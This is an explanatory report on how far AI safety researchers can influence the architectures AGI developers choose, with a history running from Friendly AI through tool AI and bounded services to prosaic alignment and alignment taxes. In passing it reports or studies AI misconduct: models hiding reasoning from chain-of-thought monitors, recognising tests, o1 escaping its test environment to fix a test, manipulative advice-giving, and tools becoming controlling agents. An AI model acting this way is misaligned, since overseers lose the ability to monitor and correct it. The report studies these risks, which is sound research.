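# Whether the alignment community can influence which AGI architectures developers pursue

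## What it means to influence an AGI architecture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can do, though researchers disagree about exactly what would qualify. In this report, "developers" means the companies trying to build AGI, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others that train the most capable models.

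The alignment community consists of researchers whose stated aim is to keep advanced AI from acting against human interests. Some work at universities and non-profits, and others for the developers. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on AI safety and were worried about the technology before they started the company to build it. The community is only one party to the wider argument about AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of factions in a debate that includes people as far apart as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Steve Bannon.

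An architecture is the basic design of an AI system, meaning how its parts compute and pass information to each other. Since about 2000, part of the alignment community has argued that some architectures would be much easier to make safe than others. Even if that is right, it only helps when developers build one of the safer architectures, and the people making the argument mostly don't decide what developers build.

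### Who decides on a design

Developers publish little about how they choose an architecture, but senior research staff seem to make the choice. When critics attacked the design of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, defended it publicly (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Executives and directors oversee the researchers and control budgets and appointments.

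Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 made its chain of command unusually visible. Under the plan in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and whose expertise is meant to include AI safety, generally elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. An outside researcher with an idea for a safer architecture has no vote in this structure, but can try to persuade the people inside, join them, build a rival system or get a government to step in.

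Cost also affects the decision. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At that scale, a safer design that needed 1% more computation for the same results would cost an extra $8 billion. Researchers call this kind of penalty an alignment tax.

### Transformers, layers and chains of thought

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in information from the positions before it, and then a small network transforms the list at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to calculate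 a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 96 layers and used 12,288 numbers for each position. In a model like this, information moves only up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, and because GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens to choose from, each one could carry at most about 16 bits. So however long the text grows, the longest chain of calculation that bypasses the text is one pass up through the layers. Researchers call the length of this chain the model's opaque serial depth.

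One pass through a model's layers allows too few steps for hard problems. Models get around this by writing down intermediate results, called the chain of thought, and reading them back in, much as a person does with long division. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens this way can carry out roughly 96,000 layer-steps in a row, producing a readable token after every 96. As Hashim points out, most of the advances in AI reasoning over the previous two years came from this technique. Developers wanted the extra steps, but the readable notes are also a valuable, unplanned benefit for anyone who wants to supervise the model.

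### Four things that safety advocates try to change

Architecture is only one of the things safety advocates can try to influence, and people often conflate them. The current example of an architectural choice is recurrent depth, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. OpenAI used it in Astra, according to a report in *The Information* that Hashim discusses. Many safety researchers had urged developers to protect readable reasoning, which the design puts at risk.

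The training method is a separate choice from the layers, because two models with identical layers can turn out very different after training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, which is how models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Safety researchers helped to develop one version of this second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to steer training and doesn't change the layers.

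The software around a model includes the tools it can use, the permissions it has and the systems that monitor it. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring requires about 20% more computation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A developer can switch a monitor on or off without any retraining.

Other advocates try to change the pace of development rather than the design. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. In November, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits, defined partly by how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures on that measure. Such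 limits would slow safe and dangerous architectures alike.

The four are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is software, but it depends on an architecture that leaves the reasoning in the text. If a new architecture moves reasoning out of the text, the monitor may still run but catch much less.

### Why the architecture might matter for safety

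The most immediate reason is that the architecture affects whether an overseer can read the system's reasoning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that monitoring chains of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour while it was training a new model. Hashim adds that chains of thought are an incomplete record of what happens inside a model. Some reasoning always takes place within a single pass through the layers, and a model can write a chain of thought that leaves out what drove its answer. Still, a transformer with a limited number of layers has to put much of a long calculation into words, which the overseer can then read. An architecture that could run much longer calculations internally would not have to write them out.

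Architecture might also affect whether a system pursues goals, though training and the surrounding software matter too. A system that chooses actions by how well they advance a goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. A system that only answers questions seems to have no such reason, which is the argument for designs that predict or advise without acting. But a freshly pretrained transformer only continues text, and developers turn it into an agent by rewarding it for completed tasks and adding software that carries out its outputs and feeds back the results. Anyone who wants AGI without goals therefore has to influence how developers train the system and what software they build around it, as well as its architecture.

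A third hope is for systems that engineers can prove will meet their specification for every possible input. They can do this for some ordinary programs, but nobody can do it for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Developers test the network instead, and testing covers only the inputs they try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible inputs that are 100 tokens long. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

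Advocates of provable designs would build the system, or at least the part that approves its actions, in a form that allows proof. The weak point is the specification, because a proof shows that a system meets a formal requirement, and "do not harm people" is not yet a formal requirement. Narrower ones are possible, such as a rule that a controller never exceeds a certain voltage. Much of the disagreement about this approach is about how far a collection of narrow guarantees would go towards making an AGI safe, which is still an open question.

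### Telling influence from coincidence

A group's counterfactual influence is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without that group. The evidence for this influence is always indirect, because the alternative never happened. The adoption of readable chains of thought, for example, is easy to mistake for the alignment community's influence. Safety researchers value them highly and the leading developers all adopted them, but developers would surely have done so even if nobody had ever worried about safety, because chains of thought made the models far more capable. At most, the community can claim credit for the later, smaller achievement of keeping them readable when a developer had a reason to let them become unreadable.

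Three tests help to sort such cases.

1. **Did the developer choose differently from what it would have chosen?** Useful evidence includes the developer's earlier plans and the behaviour of rivals that had the same commercial incentives and heard less from safety advocates.
2. **Was safety the reason?** Public statements are weak evidence here, because a company gains from presenting a commercial decision as a responsible one. Internal documents are better, and so is a choice that made the product worse.
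3. **Did the choice hold once it became costly?** A promise to avoid a design that nobody yet knows how to build costs nothing. It starts to mean something when the design works and a competitor is about to use it.

OpenAI's monitoring helps illustrate these tests. Companies don't usually take on a 20% overhead for show, which is favourable evidence on the second test. It isn't decisive, since a company also monitors its models to protect its customers and its reputation. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training, while Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause. The contrast suggests that not every developer would have paused that month, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had a worse problem. It is too early to know the result of the third test.

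The third test poses an immediate problem for promises about pace. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic could visibly break the first commitment, but it can't break the second until the others agree to slow down.

A group can also pass the first test and fail the second. If safety researchers invent a technique and developers adopt it because it sells, the researchers have changed what gets built without persuading anyone of their argument about safety. They may even have made things worse by speeding up the development of an architecture that is hard to make safe.

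### How big safety work is next to capabilities research

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, some 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. This total adds up staff numbers for roughly 115 organisations, many estimated from the organisations' websites. It leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere and many Chinese groups. It probably overcounts broad policy institutes, where only some staff work on advanced AI.

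The best-known figure for the developers alone comes from a Bloomberg column of March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which suggested that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of the column, gives Olson's count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also notes that the count leaves "safety" undefined. Mentat puts OpenAI's share at around 200 people, whereas the 2025 list of organisations has 25 there, 15 technical and 10 in governance. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. More likely, the two counts define safety differently, and only one includes people who stop users from misusing today's products. The 11,000 employees also include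 salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of *research* staff is probably higher than 3.4%.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, which has a reputation for caring about safety. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects such numbers would shift if developers coordinated on pace.

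Converting the share into dollars takes some guesswork. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power for training models. If the 6% share had applied that year, safety work would have used about $250 million of the $4.1 billion. Spending has grown very quickly since. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The 6% share can't be applied to that sum because much of it pays for answering customers' requests.

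Safety makes up a larger share of published AI research than of all AI research, because developers publish much of their safety work and keep most of their best capabilities research to themselves. Two of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, of which 999, or 8.3%, were about AI safety. In 2019 the share across the three largest conferences was 0.3%. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The same count divides the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 into 17 subfields. The largest, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside existing models. None of the 17 is the design of safer architectures, although some papers on the subject may be counted in other subfields.

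## 2000 to 2019: arguing for a safer design before AGI exists

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was the first organisation to treat alignment as a technical problem, and it hoped to produce the safe design itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. At first they wanted to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. According to MIRI's own history, the institute then moved most of its research to the problem of giving such a system good goals.

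### A safe design from a small team

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people, however intelligent they become. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since such a design would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. That excludes most of the precautions an ordinary engineer would try first, so safety depends on getting the AI's own goals right.

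*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a later paper from the institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explains how a guarantee might be possible. Nobody could prove that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who inspected it might see that it searches for winning positions. Similarly, a designer might prove what an AGI is trying to do without proving that it will succeed. The proof would also have to hold while the AI rewrote itself, perhaps through a million changes in a row, because a single bad change could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were hopeful because an AI would judge each change by its existing goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and a Friendly AI should refuse the equivalent change to its code if it can predict the result.

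Someone who had the theory could either build a Friendly AI or pass the theory to other developers to build one. People still disagree about which of these the institute intended. Yudkowsky said in a video first posted in 2011 that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. In a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), someone who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers remembered a more modest plan to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the judgment of the people who would make the decisions. The two accounts may describe different years.

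The plan depended on a few people being able to solve AGI by thinking. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, not just faster hardware. If so, a small group with the right theory could beat a large company. They admitted that the institute was too small to do all the research, and hoped to start a wider programme. The effort was still very small in October 2013, when Yudkowsky said in a strategy conversation documented by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013) that his next task was to write up the field's unsolved problems quickly, and that he might post the first version on Facebook.

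Developers instead made most of their progress by training large networks with enormous amounts of computing power, and no small group can match that with theory. Proof methods also became harder to apply, because no line of code in a trained transformer specifies its goal, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had written its goal into the code.

Critics doubted the plan well before this. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built its AGI, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the safety argument. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing.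 Dai then argued that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem. A careful team would therefore never switch its AGI on, making the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. A commenter replied that a large international project would face the same hidden problems, and that the plan should be compared with the available alternatives, which were also bad.

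The institute did reach some developers. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), the investor Jaan Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, then Google's lead AGI developer, telling other developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. There is no sign, however, that Google chose a design because of him.

DeepMind is a more consequential case. Dai points out that Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai counts this against the plan, which he thinks predictably inspired others to join the race. The same commenter replies that the talk and the introduction were separate from any attempt to build a Friendly AI, and doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat the institute to it. Both agree on the history, which is awkward for the alignment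 community because its first organisation helped to start a leading developer that then pursued a very different technical direction.

MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018, tried more engineering-heavy research from 2017, and had become pessimistic about both by 2020. It never finished an architecture to offer developers, so they never had one to reject. MIRI now says its efforts failed and wants AI development to stop.

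### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A second proposal from the same period was more modest. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then early in his career, argued in 2002 that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from the others, and called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, this would mean having defences in place before many countries or groups can make weapons.

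In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute extended differential technological development to cover ideas as well as technologies, and called the result "differential intellectual progress". They wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace work on making AI more capable, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, his series of posts on strategy, Muehlhauser lists differential technological development and forming a Friendly AI team among the things people might try.

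The argument concerns the gap between when safe methods arrive and when AGI arrives. Suppose safe methods are 20 years away and AGI is 15 years away, so safety would arrive five years late. A discovery that brings safety forward by eight years and AGI by two would put safety first, at 12 years against 13. A discovery that brings both forward by four years would still leave safety five years late, with less time for people to notice the problem. Research that helps safety can therefore be useless or harmful on balance if it helps capabilities as much, so researchers have to estimate both effects in advance.

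Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described one reason this is hard, which he called technology coupling. Work on one technology can predictably produce another, either as a step along the way or as an obvious next application. His example was whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in software. Emulation is attractive because the copy should have roughly the same motives as the original. Yudkowsky and colleagues had listed emulations of people with known motivations as one possible route to safe AI.

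Emulating a brain requires first learning a great deal about how brains compute. Well before researchers could copy a whole person, they might know enough to build an AI that uses some of the brain's methods but has no particular person's motives. Bostrom worried that this brain-inspired AI would be less safe than an emulation, so funding emulation could produce the more dangerous technology first.

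To make a safer AGI architecture competitive, its advocates have to find out how to make it perform well. A rival can then copy whatever improves performance and drop whatever makes the design safe. How serious this problem is depends on whether the performance improvements work without the safety features. If the same feature makes the design both effective and safe, a copy is safe as well.

People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but also lets a country attack first with less fear of retaliation. He also notes that Bostrom, who invented the category, named superintelligence in a 2002 paper as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could help against other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people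 would classify it that way today. Someone choosing between two AGI architectures would have even less to go on than Bostrom did.

Still, this approach has a practical advantage over persuasion because a funder or researcher can act on it without a developer's permission. It gave later researchers a reason to speed up work on designs they judged safer, as some proposed from 2022 onwards. But the developer still chooses between the available designs and may prefer one those researchers judged less safe.

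### Tools that advise and agents that act

Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a much simpler design. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result. A tool AGI would answer any question, including questions about how to make AI safe, and leave any action to people.

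His argument has four premises:

1. Calculating the best action and carrying it out are separate steps, so a programmer can replace "do it" with "show it".
2. A program that only displays its results has no goal in the world, and so no reason to trick its user.
3. Its answers would be extraordinarily useful, perhaps enough to make earlier work on Friendly AI unnecessary.
4. Developers would probably build AGI this way anyway, because nearly all software already works this way or easily could.

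Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, read a draft and conceded that the institute had never clearly answered the point about tools in writing. Yudkowsky then replied at length that a tool might be the best design, but that it would need the same specialists and much of the same research as an agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted.

Most of Yudkowsky's reply is about the word "show". If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A tool AGI would have to select an explanation that a person can follow, and its programmer would have to decide what makes one explanation better than another. If the program scores explanations by how well things turn out, a useful lie scores higher than an unwelcome truth. If it scores them by how happy the user ends up, it may do best by persuading the user to take drugs. Choosing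 what to display is therefore itself a choice of action, one that acts on the user's mind. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain, but he argued that the danger in "just make suggestions" becomes visible only when someone tries to turn the English phrase into mathematics.

He also disputed the claim that software usually gives advice rather than acting on its own. Computers move data around in memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Advisory programs seem more typical than they are because people notice the programs they interact with.

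*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, adds a problem that arises even when a tool AI is perfectly honest. If its owner asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself. Because the AI is cleverer than anyone else available, the best plan may well be to put it in charge.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen went further, arguing that people would not keep using even perfectly safe tools, because agents outperform them in two ways.

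One argument is economic. A person who has to approve each step limits the speed of the whole process. Even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of a trading decision if the person accounts for half the original time, or increase it tenfold if the person accounts for a tenth. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the reward for removing them grows. The person may also eventually contribute little. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

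The other advantage is intelligence. A system that can choose what to look at, which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database will learn more from the same resources than one that processes whatever it receives. Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it loses nothing where acting is useless and gains where acting helps. The proof holds only if the agent has enough training data to learn when acting is pointless. It also compares the best possible systems of each kind, and a developer with a fixed budget may not be able to build anything close to either.

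People told Karnofsky in 2012 that developers would build agents to gain power and outrun competitors. He replied that a developer reckless enough to do that would also ignore Friendly AI theory, because applying it would slow the project down. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it doesn't defend tool AI. Both proposals work only if the leading developer will accept some delay or lost revenue for safety. Karnofsky suggested using security measures to stop reckless developers from launching unsafe agents, which is a matter for governments rather than designers.

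### Drexler's many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought both sides had the wrong picture of general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that it could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate a document and another might propose designs for a spacecraft, while others criticise or test the designs. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything an AGI could. No single service would need long-term goals of its own. For example, a translation system might know a lot about psychology and history and still stop once it had translated the document.

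Drexler's answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice was to reward an adviser for how well its plan would work *if the client followed it*. Suppose plan A is worth 10 but only 30% of clients would follow it, while plan B is worth 6 and the adviser can talk 90% of clients into it. An adviser rewarded in training for actual results will recommend B, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 0.3 × 10 = 3. Under Drexler's proposal, A scores 10 and B scores 6, so the adviser recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. He admitted that competition may work against this, because the most popular advisers could be those that tell people what they like to hear.

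Drexler was unusually explicit about influence, writing that developers would adopt a safety strategy more readily if it fitted the direction in which AI was already moving. Companies already built and sold AI as bounded services in 2019, and he saw no compelling commercial reason to replace these with a single self-improving agent. The weakness of this position is that it gives safety advocates little to do. If developers would have built bounded services anyway, the fact that they built them isn't evidence of influence, and if they wouldn't have, the strategy loses the advantage of fitting existing practice. Drexler expected that somebody would eventually build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, and he saw no sharp line between a safe collection of services and an unsafe agent. He hoped that the services would arrive first and help people to control whatever came later.

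Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, is the most useful criticism of Drexler's proposal. Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

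Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that impression. In machine learning, systems trained as a whole had also repeatedly done better than systems whose parts were designed by people. And if many services need the same basic abilities, building those abilities once takes less work than building them separately for each service.

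He then argued that even if the collection worked, it would gradually become more like an agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep them. Someone may then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

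Drexler circulated his text as a series of documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among safety researchers. The tool AI dispute also took place within that community, on LessWrong. These were mostly arguments among alignment researchers about what developers should build, and developers were not the main audience.

### What developers sell in 2026

Developers now sell agents that browse the web, write and run software, and send email or buy things through their customers' accounts. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that building agents makes business sense because users want them. They also argue that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

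Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up very well, but Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents. ChatGPT was close to a tool when OpenAI released it in 2022, since it answered questions and left people to decide what to do. Plenty of people still use AI that way. Tools seem to have come first because a network trained to predict text is naturally good at producing answers, not because anyone had accepted an argument that tools were safer. Developers moved on to agents once their models could do the work.

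It also proved easy to turn a tool into an agent. By one recollection, within weeks of outside programmers getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it act alone. Karnofsky's first premise still holds, because the software that carries out a model's outputs is separate and a developer can remove it. His second premise is now weaker. Developers train models to complete tasks, and the network that only advises one customer may be the same one that acts for another. That network would keep any habits it learned in training even if a developer removed its access to the outside world.

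The evidence on intelligence is more mixed than Gwern's proof suggests. Modern models get much of their ability from pretraining on a fixed collection of text, which involves no choices by the model. Some researchers conclude that most of the ability comes from a large predictor and that agency is a fairly small addition. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought then made the models much better at hard problems. A model that writes out its reasoning is in effect choosing how much computation to use, one of the kinds of choice Gwern listed in 2016. So far the best systems combine a large predictor with agency, which makes it harder to persuade developers to leave agency out.

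Drexler's forecast has been more accurate about how AI improves than about the form it takes. AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, mostly through tasks that people assign to it, and so far no single system has entered a runaway loop of rewriting itself. Developers also use some AI systems to check others. But they sell the same general model to translators, programmers and scientists, much as Ngo expected, because it is cheaper to train broad abilities once. The model is limited mostly by its instructions, its permissions and the software around it, and a customer or developer can loosen those limits without building anything new.

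## From 2016: the case for aligning whatever developers build

Friendly AI, tool AI and bounded services were proposals for what developers should build. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI by 2018, asked what safety researchers could do if developers built AGI with roughly the methods they already had. He called such a system prosaic AGI, because it would reproduce human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research on making such systems safe.

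Christiano thought nobody yet knew how to do this. In 2016 a programmer could write a reinforcement learning program that might outperform people if it ran on enough computers, but nobody could write one that would pursue what people want rather than some score that is easy to calculate. His example was an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. The shareholders would do well as long as they controlled its hardware and the law could restrain it. If it became too powerful for them or the law to control, nothing in its training would make it act on their behalf.

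He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He wanted it to be the field's largest focus partly because he thought the chance was much higher if AGI came soon, which is also when early work would matter most. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer.

Researchers could also start before they knew which design developers would choose. Suppose four designs are equally likely. A team that prepares for all four does at most four times the work of a team that knows the right one. More generally, Christiano argued that if the most likely design has probability *p*, knowing the right design in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. He expected this factor to be small, because the details most likely to matter were large-scale decisions about architecture, and there are few of those.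 The alignment proposals of the time also depended only weakly on such details.

If Christiano was right, influence over architecture would matter much less, because safety researchers would only have to persuade developers to add a method that made their preferred design safe. He did not rule out a change of design, but he thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence that prosaic alignment was impossible before they seriously shifted to another approach. Research on prosaic alignment would therefore produce either a usable method or the best available argument for building something else.

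### Five premises about leverage

Christiano and later writers argued different parts of a broader case, set out below, that safety researchers have little influence over design.

1. Developers choose a design mainly for its performance and cost.
2. Rivals take customers from a developer that accepts worse performance or higher costs for the sake of safety.
3. Safety researchers are too few to make a different design competitive themselves.
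4. They disagree about which design would be safer.
5. A safety method for a design that nobody builds goes unused.

If all of this is true, safety researchers will usually achieve more by working on the designs developers already favour.

**Performance and cost.** Developers do spend money on safety. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano predicted that alignment would take 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and doubted that the money would buy much useful research. Christiano also expected concern about risk to delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median scenario for things going badly. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July 2026 is near the bottom of Christiano's range, but it is a share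 of research computing, not total investment. A safety budget shows that a developer cares about safety, but not that it would give up the design it prefers, since it can spend heavily on testing and monitoring a system whose design it chose for performance.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive, because customers who buy access to a model can easily switch to a competitor. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways.

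OpenAI's later decision to accept about 20% more computation for monitoring suggests that competing developers can accept more overhead than this. But a developer that starts losing customers can switch off a monitor the same day, while changing the architecture would require training another model.

Leike also wrote that competition matters much less for a system that does alignment research inside the company and is never sold. Suppose this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model. Using a safer system that costs 1,000% extra to run would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. The safer system would still have to produce its results before the more dangerous model was ready.

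Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and most of them work on something other than architecture. A small group can still change a field. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose laboratory notes filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations that anyone could use. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but they had Google's computers, and thousands of engineers have since improved the design. A new architecture has to compete with the transformer as it is now.

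Safety researchers can agree that a feature is dangerous without agreeing on the best design, and a warning against that feature may be all a developer needs. But a developer that accepts the warning will ask what to build instead, and then the researchers' disagreements matter again. These disagreements are about more than taste. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that a realistic measure can promote alignment in one sense of the word and set it back in another, partly because researchers have different threats in mind.

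This premise also counts against prosaic alignment, because methods that depend on the old design may be useless if developers move to a new one. This is one reason the researcher Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AGI safe before anybody has built it. Christiano's reply, which nobody can check until the new design exists, was that whatever AGI developers eventually build will probably share many techniques with current systems, so much of the work should carry over.

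The argument depends mostly on the premise about competition. Without competitive pressure, a persuasive argument and a sympathetic chief scientist might be enough to change a design. This premise also varies most from case to case, because the penalty for choosing a safer design depends on how large its disadvantages are and how close the rivals are.

### Measuring the alignment tax

When a developer chooses between architectures, the alignment tax is what it gives up by building the safer one instead of the best alternative. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, extra development cost and delay. He measures lost performance by how much more computation the safer model needs to match the alternative. If the safer model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives the tax as 40%. His own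 definition makes it 30%, because the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to ordinary models of a similar size. Developers don't need to be persuaded to adopt a safety method that customers like, so their adopting one is poor evidence that they will listen when a method would put them at a disadvantage.

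Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to compare with a developer's lead. If a safer design takes three months longer to build and rivals carry on as before, the lead shrinks by three months.

| Developer's lead | Cost of the safer design | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months ahead |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months behind |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | about 1 week ahead |

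The developer with a six-month lead can adopt the design and stay in front, but the one with a one-month lead can't, however sincerely its staff believe in the design. The last row shows that if technical research cuts the delay from three months to three weeks, even the developer with the shorter lead can do so too.

Persuasion still matters, because few developers would willingly use up their whole lead. Suppose the developer with a six-month lead will give up a third of it for safety. It would accept a two-month delay, so it rejects the design that takes three months longer. Safety researchers could get the design adopted either by persuading the developer to give up half its lead or by cutting the delay to two months. A developer with a one-month lead would accept only a one-month delay, even if fully persuaded. An argument that would change the design at one company may therefore achieve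 nothing at another, or at the same company a year later when a rival has caught up.

The example leaves out a few complications. If rivals adopt the safer design too, they are also delayed and the leader keeps its lead, so each developer has to guess what the others will do. Developers also don't know exactly how far ahead they are. And the delay may recur with each new generation of models, in which case a design that takes three extra months each time would use up a six-month lead in two generations.

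### Are real leads long enough?

Six months is close to one estimate of a real lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around that time if the United States paused on its own. The gap between the leading American developers can be much smaller, and they are the rivals most likely to take each other's customers.

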